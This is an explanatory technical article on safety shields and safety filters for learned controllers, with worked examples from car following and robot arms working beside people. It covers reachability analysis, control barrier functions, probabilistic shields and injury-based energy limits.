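# Safety shields for learned controllers in human-robot interaction and autonomous driving

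## What a safety shield is and what it assumes

A safety shield is a runtime component that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks, changes or replaces the action if it could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision. Control engineers often call the same component a safety filter. The nominal controller, which proposes the actions, can be a hand-written program, a motion planner, a person at a steering wheel or a learned controller, which is a policy for choosing actions produced by training. Learned controllers can handle tasks that are hard to write rules for, but training does not guarantee what they will do in a particular situation. This matters most where a mistake can injure someone, as with a robot arm in a shared workspace or a car in traffic.

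Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposed attaching a small component to a chip design too complex to verify. The component would correct the design's outputs only when they were about to violate one of a few critical properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem et al., 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and tested it on simulated tasks, including one with a toy car.

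### Why training gives no guarantee

The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., Communications of the ACM, November 2025) explains why reinforcement learning is unsafe both during and after training. During training, the policy has to try actions whose consequences are unknown. After training, it picks the actions it estimates to be best, and those estimates can be wrong.

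Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses something like a reward penalty for each collision, which discourages collisions but does not rule them out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a hand-made reward may overlook a detail that the policy then exploits, and that even a correct reward can produce a policy that performs poorly in situations unlike those it was trained on. Testing is of limited help because dangerous events are often rare. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, observe that a statistical assessment can miss such events even when the system's viability depends on handling them.

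Engineers prove a property of the shield, which is explicit and comparatively simple, rather than of the policy. The property holds whatever the policy proposes.

### The switching rule

The designer begins with the set of forbidden states, F, such as those where a robot's hand overlaps a person's body or two cars occupy the same stretch of road. A system can be outside F and still be unable to avoid entering it, as when a drone is flying towards a wall too fast to avoid hitting it. The shield therefore needs a fallback, a manoeuvre or simple controller that takes over when a proposal fails the check, such as braking to a stop. It also needs a safe set, S, containing the states from which the fallback can keep the system out of F forever, under the shield's assumptions. The simplest members of S are "invariably safe" states, in which the system can remain safely without limit. The usual example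 is a robot arm at rest.

Let x be the current state and u the proposed action. Let D be the set of responses that the shield allows for, meaning everything that people, other vehicles, wind or modelling error might do before the next check. A model f gives the next state, f(x, u, d), for each response d in D. The rule is then:

- if f(x, u, d) lies in S for every d in D, execute u;
- otherwise, execute the fallback.

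Each occasion on which the shield changes or replaces the proposed action is an intervention.

Induction over control cycles shows that the rule keeps the system in S. The base case is that the system starts in S, which assumes that someone switches the shield on in a safe state and that the sensors measure the state correctly or within an error that the calculation includes. Suppose that the system is in S at cycle k. If the check passes, every response in D leads to a state in S, provided that the model covers the machine's real motion, so the next state is in S if the real response is in D. If the check fails, the fallback acts and, by the definition of S, leads to another state in S. This step requires brakes or motors that can carry out the fallback and a computer that finishes the check before the cycle ends. In both cases the system is in S at cycle k + 1, and therefore at every later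 cycle.

Since S contains no forbidden state, the system never enters F. This rules out harm only if F includes every outcome that people would count as harm. The check must also cover the motion between cycles, because a fast arm could otherwise hit a person's hand between two cycles even if the state at each one is safe.

This argument does not depend on the nominal controller. Hsu and colleagues state the result as a theorem that holds for every task policy, learned or not, and they note that the shield only has to keep the fallback available and may never run it. Independence from the controller makes shields attractive for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to analyse. It also means that a successful test with a hand-written controller relies on the same proof as a test with a learned one, though the two may trigger very different numbers of interventions.

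The argument does not show that a shielded robot will be useful, since a robot that never moves also satisfies it. It is usually easy to find some safe set but hard to find one large enough to work in. Conservatism is the loss of useful behaviour when a shield blocks actions that would have been safe. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not identify a safe gap for joining a motorway in moderate traffic and took the next exit instead.

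### An example: following another car

A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind another at 25 m/s. The rear car reacts in 0.3 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². The fallback is to brake to a stop in the lane, and the forbidden states are those in which the gap is zero.

During the reaction time the car covers 30 × 0.3 = 9 m, and braking takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m. If the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s², its shortest stopping distance is 25²/(2 × 8) = 39.1 m. The required gap is therefore

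9 + 75 − 39.1 = 44.9 m.

If the designer assumes instead that the leader never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the leader's shortest stopping distance grows to 52.1 m and the required gap falls to 31.9 m. Both shields have the same sensors, brakes and proof, so the 13 m difference comes entirely from the assumption about how hard the leader will brake. If the leader stopped instantly, perhaps because it hit a stationary lorry, the required gap would be the full 84 m.

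The required gap marks the edge of the safe set, and the shield has to act before the car reaches it. Suppose the shield checks ten times a second and allows for a leader braking at 8 m/s². At 30 m/s the car travels 3 m between checks, so the shield lets the policy hold that speed only if the gap is at least 47.9 m. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the minimum rises to 49.0 m, because the car will travel slightly further before the next check and will then need slightly more distance to stop.

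### Masking, replacement and projection

At a gap of 48.5 m, a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² fails the check, but holding speed would pass. Krasowski and colleagues classify shields for reinforcement learning by what happens in such a case.

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the options were accelerating, holding speed and braking, the shield would remove accelerating. Action replacement lets the policy choose, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, commonly the fallback, which here is braking at 6 m/s². Action projection also acts after the choice, but uses the safe action nearest to the one proposed, here an acceleration of about 1 m/s². Könighofer and colleagues call restricting the choice beforehand pre-shielding and correcting it afterwards post-shielding.

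Masking leaves the final choice of action to the policy, but the shield must identify a large part of the safe actions in every state, whereas the other methods can start by checking a single proposed action. If the shield can verify only one or two actions in time, the policy has too few options to learn properly. Replacement by a fallback requires the least computation, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option in complex situations with little time. Projection changes the proposed action as little as possible but requires solving an optimisation problem in each cycle. During training, it also makes the policy try actions on the boundary of the safe range disproportionately often.

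The same authors compared all these forms on learned policies in simulation, using an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor stabilising itself in two dimensions. None of the forms violated the safety specification. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and a small penalty for each intervention improved training further. Neither task involves a person or another vehicle, so the ranking may not hold in traffic or at a shared workbench.

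When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the reward that follows comes from the action the machine executed, not the one the policy proposed, so it is unclear what reward the proposed action should receive. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either penalizing the unsafe action or assigning it the reward that the substitute earned. With either method, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

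### Computing the check

The rule requires a way to decide whether the next state will lie in S. Most shields do this with reachability analysis, control barrier functions or synthesis from temporal logic.

Synthesis from temporal logic suits systems that a designer can describe with a finite number of states. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". A program combines these statements with a coarse model of the environment and treats the result as a game between the system and an opponent who always picks the worst response. The program first marks the forbidden states. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the system into a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The remaining states form the safe set.

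Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and leave no room for more. This limit was not in the specification and was found by solving the game, which has 602 states. The weakness of the approach is that the game can become too large to solve. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

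Reachability analysis works directly with continuous positions and speeds. A reachable set contains all states or positions that a robot, vehicle or person could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on motion. A shield can compute these sets forwards while the machine is running. It takes the proposed action for one cycle, appends the fallback, and calculates where the machine and nearby people could be at each moment. It accepts the proposal if the machine's set never overlaps with the people's sets and the manoeuvre ends in an invariably safe state. The shield doesn't need a complete map of S, because it can store the last manoeuvre that passed and carry it out if the next proposal fails. A poor fallback makes the shield more conservative, because it has to step in earlier if, for example, the car brakes weakly.

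Reachability analysis can also run backwards from the forbidden states. The Hamilton-Jacobi method assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin to F that results when the machine steers as well as possible and the disturbance acts as badly as possible. If g(x) is the present margin, the computation repeats

V(x) ← min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

until the values stop changing. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set that any fallback could achieve, so a shield built on them blocks nothing unnecessarily, given its model. The cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the direct numerical method at six. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but a check that rests on the approximation alone loses its guarantee.

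A control barrier function replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded one. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The shield limits how fast h may decrease, in the simplest form by requiring dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α, so the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as the state approaches the boundary.

In the following example, h can be the actual gap minus the required gap. For a car at speed v, a leader at speed w and leader braking of up to 8 m/s²,

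h = gap − 0.3v − v²/12 + w²/16.

At 30 m/s, with the leader braking as hard as the model permits, dh/dt = −30 − 5.3a, where a is the car's own acceleration and takes effect at once. With α = 2 per second, the car may hold its speed as long as it has at least 15 m to spare. With 10 m to spare it has to brake at 1.9 m/s², and with nothing to spare at 5.7 m/s², which is still within its braking limit of 6 m/s². The shield therefore intervenes gradually, whereas one that simply switches would do nothing until late and then brake fully. In each cycle the shield picks the acceleration closest to the proposed one that meets the condition, and this calculation is fast enough to run on board.

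Finding h is hard. A few lines of algebra are enough for two cars in one lane, but Hsu and colleagues know of no general, tractable method for complicated robots, and Krasowski and colleagues single out moving obstacles as a particular difficulty.

### Guarantees relative to a model

The proof covers the real world only as far as F, D and f describe it. Könighofer and colleagues list among the key points of their article that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world, and that if the model misses something relevant to safety, the shield cannot prevent the resulting harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vision system, where a shield can ensure that the machine never enters a state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that the cameras have classified an object correctly. On the road, a shield built on the assumption that the car ahead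 brakes at no more than 6 m/s² can work exactly as designed at a gap of 31.9 m, and the controlled car will still hit the car ahead if that car brakes at 8 m/s².

Hsu and colleagues argue that a formal guarantee states the conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not occur, much as a manufacturer specifies the roads and weather for which it has designed a vehicle. They are answering some critics' objection that such guarantees promise an impossible absolute safety. The reply is fair, but it means that a guarantee depends heavily on its conditions, and some of these are conventions about blame as much as facts about motion. Many shields count a car stopped in its lane as invariably safe, although a lorry can still hit it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to guarantee only "legal" or "passive" safety, a standard that excludes unavoidable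 collisions caused by others.

A designer who doubts the model can make D larger. The shield's guarantee holds only if the model over-approximates the real system, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do. Each enlargement rules out some useful behaviour, as the increase from 31.9 m to 44.9 m to 84 m shows, and a robot that allows for every movement a person could make may end up unable to move at all. Some shields narrow D again by observing how a particular person behaves. According to Hsu and colleagues, such shields usually lose the all-time guarantee unless the designer adds further assumptions about human behaviour.

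Another response is to use a probabilistic shield, which does not require certainty. It accepts an action if the system can still keep the chance of harm below some threshold over a fixed number of steps. In a simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a learned policy flew a delivery drone through a grid of buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that wind would push it aside. A shield with a threshold of zero made the drone take the long way round. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, the policy flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-threshold shield or no shield.

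A check of this kind counts only the risk still to come, not the risk already taken. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this flaw with an example of four steps in a row, where a risky action at each step leads to harm with probability 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 permits the risky action every time, because the policy could always choose safe actions from the next step on. A policy that takes the risky action every time leads to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent.

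*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield enforcing a probability threshold cannot both guarantee safety and leave every already safe policy alone. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes.) A shield against any possibility of harm can do both. The counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the system left or right, with a harmful and a harmless action on each side and a permitted probability of harm of one half. A policy that takes the harmful action on only one side meets the requirement, but a policy that takes it on both sides is certain to do harm. The shield observes only the side on which the coin has landed, so it has to block the harmful action on at least one side, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the harmful action only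 there. The paper also presents shields that keep the safety guarantee and permit more as they process more records of past behaviour, although a permissive one can require a large number of records.

All these probabilistic shields assume that the transition probabilities are known. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They sample what follows each action in each state, calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability, and build the shield against the worst values within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within these intervals, every policy the shield admits meets the safety threshold. The designer chooses the confidence level for this guarantee, which was 95 per cent in their experiments.

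They tested the method on learned policies in a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, all simulated. The robust shields met the threshold, while shields that used single best estimates of the probabilities often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate. With little data, however, the robust shields lowered the reward, and in one Pacman variant the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement.

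The method still requires the designer to know in advance which transitions can occur, or to assume a minimum probability for each, because no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. For example, a lead vehicle might brake harder than any in the data.

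## A robot arm that stops before a person can reach it

A robot arm beside a person is one of the simpler cases for a shield, because the arm can stop within a fraction of a second and stay where it is. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a shield for a six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person is working. The nominal controller is a policy trained with reinforcement learning to move the arm to a target position. The fallback is to brake to a complete stop, and the shield guarantees that the arm is at rest before a person can touch it. All the tests were in simulation.

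### Speed and separation monitoring

The rule, called speed and separation monitoring, comes from the safety standards for industrial robots. The robot may move near a person, but it has to slow down as the distance shrinks and stop before contact is possible. A person may still touch a stationary arm, so the only forbidden states are those in which a moving arm touches someone.

Thumm and Althoff cite the 2021 text of the standard ISO 10218-1. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the rule is now in ISO 10218-2:2025, and the formulas for the protective distance, previously in a separate technical specification, have become a binding annex. That standard also describes a method that permits contact within limits on force and pressure.

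The classical calculation considers only motion along the line between the arm and the person. Let the arm approach at speed v and the person at speed w. The arm reacts after a time T and then brakes at a rate a, and C is a margin for errors. The required distance is

w(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C.

The first term is the distance the person covers before the arm stops, and the next two are the arm's reaction and braking distances. The formula resembles the one for following another car, except that the person is moving toward the arm instead of away from it.

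*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses w = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m. With these values, an arm may approach a person 2 m away at up to 1.4 m/s and a person 1 m away at up to 0.56 m/s. It must stand still at 0.49 m. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) points out that installers often need larger distances, since the standard gives lower bounds that depend on the perception system and the workplace.

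The rule can greatly reduce productivity. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work next to recorded human movements, using a hand-written controller. Under the classical formula, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its nominal speed and completed 41 laps. With a shield that used a control barrier function and the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the arm and person would come during braking, it averaged 81 per cent and completed 789 laps. Part of this gain may have come from letting the arm leave the planned path slightly, which the classical version did not allow. The faster arm also reached 93 per cent of its waypoints instead of all of them.

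Using the prediction also reduced protection somewhat. In tests on a physical arm with live tracking of a person, when the person moved quickly, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the margin while the arm was still moving towards them. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would slow the arm down again.

Thumm and Althoff still assume worst-case movement by the person, but they check where each part of the arm will be instead of using the single formula. The arm can pass close to someone without slowing down if the two could not touch before it stops. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots near people, includes this shield, which uses speed and separation monitoring by default.

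### Pairing each step with a way to stop

The policy observes the joint positions and speeds, the target, the position of the arm's tip, and the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the tip. It then chooses a new position for each of the six joints, at most 0.4 rad (23 degrees) from the current one. A planner turns the chosen positions into a smooth intended trajectory.

The shield applies the forward reachability check to only the next 4 ms of this trajectory, together with a failsafe trajectory that follows them. The failsafe trajectory brakes the arm along the same path to a complete stop.

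While the arm carries out one 4 ms step, the shield checks the next. If the check fails, the arm begins the failsafe trajectory the shield stored in the previous cycle, so the arm always has a verified way to stop.

When a check fails, the arm starts to brake, but the shield keeps checking intended trajectories and the arm returns to normal motion as soon as one passes. An intervention can therefore be a barely noticeable slowdown or a long stop until someone moves away.

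The failsafe trajectory stays on the intended path, so the planner saves computing time by recalculating only the speed along that path in each cycle. For the same reason, the shield can slow the arm but cannot steer it around a person, so the policy has to learn any detours.

The program uses a simpler method to avoid the table. If the policy picks a joint position that would make the arm hit the table, the program draws random positions until it finds one that wouldn't.

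### How far a hand moves while the arm brakes

The shield builds the reachable sets of the arm and the person from capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. A capsule contains all points within a fixed radius of a line segment, so two capsules overlap only if the distance between their segments is at most the sum of their radii. This test is quick enough to repeat for every pairing of an arm link with a body part.

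The size of the person's set depends on how long the arm takes to stop. In normal operation, each joint turns at up to 2 rad/s, with limits of 2 rad/s² on acceleration and 15 rad/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These limits put little strain on the joints. For the failsafe trajectory, Thumm and Althoff raise the acceleration and jerk limits to the manufacturer's physical limits, 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³.

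At full speed, the braking deceleration takes 10/400 = 0.025 s to build up and as long to fade. The total stopping time is

2/10 + 10/400 = 0.225 s.

The shield assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, so a hand can travel 0.45 m while the arm brakes hard to a stop. With the gentle limits, the arm would need 1.13 s to stop, and the hand could travel 2.27 m. The arm therefore needs hard braking to work at speed within about half a metre of a person.

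The arm also moves while it brakes. A joint at full speed turns another 0.225 rad before stopping, which moves a point half a metre from that joint by about 11 cm, or further if other joints are turning the same way.

The policy chooses an action every 200 ms, which is long enough for a decision such as going around someone. The shield checks every 4 ms, and each check took about 0.5 ms on a laptop. If the shield ran only when the policy acted, it would have to verify the whole action and the stop after it, a total of 0.425 s, in which a hand can move 0.85 m. Checking every 4 ms reduces that distance to the 0.45 m a hand can move during the stop, plus 8 mm for the step before it.

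The limit of 0.4 rad per action also follows from the timing of the actions. At 2 rad/s a joint turns 0.4 rad in 200 ms, so the arm can still be moving when the next action arrives. Every intended trajectory ends at rest, so with a smaller limit the arm would stop after each action.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions besides the arm starting at rest. The first is that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, a limit taken from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast parts of the body approach machinery. A hand moving at 3 m/s would cover 0.68 m while the arm braked, and the proof would not apply. The second is that the sensors locate the person's joints within a known error, for example by motion capture. Light curtains would also work, but they would make the check more conservative. The third is that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly, though Thumm and Althoff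 refer to an earlier method that allows for deviations.

### Training with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without. They combined soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied behaviour during training, with hindsight experience replay, which stores extra copies of the arm's experience with the target changed to a position the arm reached. This lets the policy learn even from failed attempts. Each episode lasted up to 100 actions, or 20 seconds, and ended early if the arm reached its target or collided.

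The simulated person's movements came from a single motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and working with a wrench-like turning motion. The program varied the recording by shifting the person up to 20 cm in each horizontal direction and delaying the start by up to one second.

In the first experiment, the targets were random. The unshielded policy had dangerous collisions, in which the arm hit the person while moving, in about 20 per cent of episodes, while the shielded policy had none. At the end of training, both reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster.

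About 25 per cent of the shielded policy's episodes ran out of time. Thumm and Althoff checked the failures by hand and found that the person was blocking the way to the target in most of them. In the remaining 10 per cent, the person walked into the stationary arm. The rule permits such contact, but it ended the episode and so counted as a failure. Neither percentage is a good forecast for a real workshop, because a person replayed from a recording cannot notice a stationary arm and step aside, as most people would.

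The equal success rates are consistent with *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which proves that training under a shield does not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach, as long as the shield is permissive enough. The arm experiment cannot confirm that this shield is permissive enough, because blocked targets limited the success rates of both policies.

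For the second experiment, Thumm and Althoff chose the start and the target so that the shortest path led through the person. The target was never blocked, but the policy had to take a longer path or wait until the person left.

Without the shield, the arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes during the second half, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person, probably because the arm stopped before a collision and could then try something else. Collisions ended the episode for the unshielded arm, so it seldom got past the person. Thumm and Althoff also gave the unshielded policy a large penalty for collisions and let it act 50 or 250 times a second, but neither change helped.

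The absence of dangerous collisions follows from the proof, so it should hold for any human movement that satisfies the proof's assumptions. The detour might not work with someone who moves differently, because the policy learned it from one recording, with small shifts in place and time. The shield would still stop the arm, but the arm might spend much of its time waiting.

### Penalising interventions

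Frequent stops are a problem even when they are safe. Sudden braking strains the hardware and can be unpleasant for people nearby, and the arm takes time to restart. The shield in *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) samples joint positions around the current one to find a region that is almost free of collisions. Rather than stopping the arm by default, it shortens any action that would leave that region. On learned policies for two types of arm, it reduced performance less than half as much as an existing shield did. However, the method requires nearly still surroundings, so it does not replace the stopping rule next to a moving person.

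The usual way to make interventions less frequent is to reduce the reward each time the shield intervenes. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated task without an arm, in which a small mobile robot has to reach the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of −0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. With −0.1, the policy learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its reward fell sharply. Krasowski and colleagues had found a small penalty helpful on their pendulum and quadrotor, so the right size seems to depend on the task.

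A fixed penalty is the same for slightly unsafe and very unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters for shields that substitute the nearest safe action. If the highest safe acceleration for a car is 1 m/s², proposals of 1.5 and 2 m/s² both become 1 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that the first was closer to being safe. A penalty equal to the squared size of the correction would be 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second, which would push the policy towards the safe range during training.

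The size of this kind of penalty appears to matter less. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a drone in a figure of eight, with a shield that kept it within set limits. In simulation, they varied the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the average score stayed between 202 and 214 out of a possible 250. A policy trained with neither the shield nor a penalty scored 200 when they added the shield afterwards.

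On a real drone, a policy trained with neither the shield nor a penalty for leaving the permitted range scored 264 out of 375. A policy trained with only a fixed penalty scored 312, and the best policy trained with the shield scored 316, so most of the improvement did not require training with the shield.

Proportional penalties can still be too large. Markgraf and colleagues found that high weights sometimes lowered performance considerably on a simulated pendulum. Proportional penalties are also harder to apply to the arm, because its shield brakes instead of choosing the nearest safe action, so the size of the correction is a poor measure of how unsafe the proposed action was.

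### Checking the whole action in advance

Thumm and colleagues propose two methods that change an action before it can trigger the brakes. At the start of each action, both methods check the entire action and a stop after it. The ordinary shield checks only one short step followed by a stop, so an action can pass at first and lead to braking halfway through. If the arm's reachable set overlaps with the person's at any point in the longer check, the program looks for another action.

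Proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the longer check. If none passes within a fixed number of attempts, the program uses a neutral action, such as staying in place.

Proactive projection looks for an action close to the one the policy proposed. It draws a straight line from the arm's current position to the position at the end of the checked motion, and moves the target back along the line to the furthest point the arm can reach without entering the person's reachable set. If the arm is already inside that set, the new target is the nearest point outside it. The program then checks the motion to the new target, because the planned trajectory may be unsafe even if the straight line is safe. If the check fails, the program moves the target closer a few more times before falling back on the neutral action.

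Neither method has to find a safe action every time, because the ordinary shield keeps running and can still brake. The methods affect only how often it has to brake. Another approach accounts for the shield's future overrides during planning.

Thumm and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated reaching task with a six-joint arm and a person who followed recorded movements. The learned policy observed only the direction and distance to the target and the distance to the person's head. With the ordinary shield, the arm triggered failsafe braking in 2.5 per cent of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Each method reduced the rate to about 0.25 per cent. Replacement did not lower performance, but projection lowered it slightly.

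These percentages include only failsafe braking, not the times the program replaced the policy's action beforehand, which are also interventions in the wider sense. The methods mainly turn abrupt stops into changes of direction. This matters to a person standing next to the arm, but it does not mean that the policy itself proposes safer actions.

The results differed on the mobile robot, where projection greatly reduced interventions with only a small loss of reward, while replacement often failed to find a random action that passed the check. Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping interventions below a limit. This method learned the mobile robot's tasks but earned less reward than projection. On the arm, it did not achieve both good performance and few interventions, even after extensive tuning.

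The button task also showed that a full stop is a safe fallback only if the place where the robot stops cannot become forbidden. When the robot touches the correct button, that button can immediately become a wrong one, which puts a robot resting on it in a forbidden state. Thumm and colleagues therefore left wrong buttons out of the shield's guarantee, and the shielded robot did press some.

Finally, they ran the trained policies on a physical arm, a Schunk LWA 4P, with a person nearby. They report from a video that the policy with the ordinary shield completed the task consistently. With replacement or projection, the arm moved away from the space the person could reach, and it moved more smoothly, with fewer interventions. They give no counts for these runs, so the tenfold reduction was measured only in simulation.

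## A robot arm that may touch people within injury limits

A robot arm that must be at rest before anyone can touch it cannot take a tool from a person's hand, because the gripper has to keep moving through the last few centimetres. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s could reach a gripper 5 cm away in about 31 ms, but the arm that Thumm and Althoff simulated needs 225 ms to stop from full speed. Under this rule, the arm would have to approach the hand slowly and stop before reaching it.

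*Human-Robot Gym* uses the stopping rule for most of its tasks and has a separate mode for handovers, in which the arm may touch the person. The shield slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact, so the last 5 cm take ten seconds.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) replaces this fixed speed with a limit on the arm's kinetic energy at contact. Its system, SARA shield ("Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis"), follows power and force limiting, a method in the safety standards that permits contact if the force, pressure or energy stays below limits for pain and injury. The forbidden states are those in which the arm touches someone with too much energy.

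Thumm and colleagues designed SARA shield for autonomous robots, whose paths can change at any time. In their tests, however, the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path, so the results measure the performance of the shield and not of a learned policy.

### From a possible contact to a permitted energy

Like the earlier shield, SARA shield checks each step of the intended motion together with a failsafe trajectory. It divides this combined motion into short intervals and, in each one, compares the reachable sets of the arm's links with those of the person's body parts. If no link's set overlaps with a body part's set, the arm proceeds at full speed. If any do, the shield checks whether the contact could trap the person.

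A person's hand that can move away tolerates a much harder impact than one pinned against a table. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe force for free contact was up to 20 times that for clamping. A shield that cannot distinguish the two kinds of contact has to apply the clamping limit to both.

Clamping can happen between a link and a fixed object, or between two links. The simplest cautious rule would assume clamping whenever the body part could touch both surfaces. Someone working at a table would trigger that rule constantly, so the program rules out clamping in some of these cases:

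- The gap is wider than the body part. The program uses body measurements that 95 per cent of people do not exceed, and someone has to inform it if a larger person is at work.
- Every point of the link is moving away from the surface. Checking the nearest point is not enough, because one end of a link can rise while the other swings down. The program calculates a lower bound on the speed at which any point of the link moves away, allowing for acceleration and jerk during the interval.
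- The arm's design prevents the two links from trapping anything.

The robot can also clamp two body parts together in a gap that is too wide to clamp either one alone. For example, a gripper 6 cm above a table can clamp two stacked hands that are each 4 cm thick, but not a single one. The program therefore groups all body parts that might touch each other, including those of different people. It adds up their thicknesses and applies the strictest clamping limit in the group.

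Finally, the program compares the arm's energy with a limit for the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the tool. The energy is

E = ½ q̇ᵀ B q̇,

where q̇ lists the joint speeds and B, the inertia matrix, describes how the arm's mass resists motion in its current posture. For a contact with a particular link, the program sets the speeds of all joints beyond that link to zero, because they do not move it.

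If the arm's energy exceeds the limit in any interval when contact is possible, the whole trajectory fails the check and the arm starts to brake. Often it only has to slow down, because its energy must be below the limit only when contact could occur.

### What the limits mean in metres per second

Reflected mass gives a simpler picture of these limits. It is the mass that a person would feel if a point on the arm pushed them in a given direction, and it changes with the arm's posture. In one of the experiments it was 4.261 kg. Since E = ½mv², a limit of 0.49 J corresponds to

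v = √(2 × 0.49 / 4.261) = 0.48 m/s.

The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.261 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt tool, free or clamped | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, edged tool, free | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand, edged tool, clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Face, blunt tool, free or clamped | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

The shield may require lower speeds than these because it counts the energy of all the relevant joints, including motion that is not towards the person. The strictest limit in the table still allows a speed about 19 times the 5 mm/s of the older handover mode.

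The draft ISO standard that Thumm and colleagues used also has a reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. A mass of 4.261 kg moving at that speed has a kinetic energy of 0.13 J, which is harmless for a hand struck by a blunt tool but more than six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge. Thumm and colleagues argue that the mode does not guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

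The limits for blunt tools come from the ISO draft, and most of those for sharp tools come from two experimental studies on substitutes for human tissue. These sources are not fully consistent. For a freely moving hand, the limit is 2 J for a wedge-shaped tool but only 0.49 J for a blunt one, even though the wedge should be at least as harmful. This is probably because the wedge limit comes from a study of skin damage, while the blunt limit comes from a standard that also aims to prevent pain.

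In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of shield with different energy limits. For a hand, they set the limits at 0.265 J for free contact and 0.014 J for clamping. For a robot that puts a fork in a person's mouth, they used 0.001 J to protect the eye. With a reflected mass of 4.261 kg, that limit would allow a speed of only 2 cm/s.

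### How much work the arm gets done

To compare SARA shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling robot modules. Each person spent three minutes on each task in the workspace of a stationary arm, which gave 30 recordings. They then replayed the recordings in simulation while the arm moved between two places on the table. They measured how far the arm got along its path, as a percentage of how far it would have got without a shield.

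| Method, with a blunt tool | Path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit the speed according to reflected mass | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

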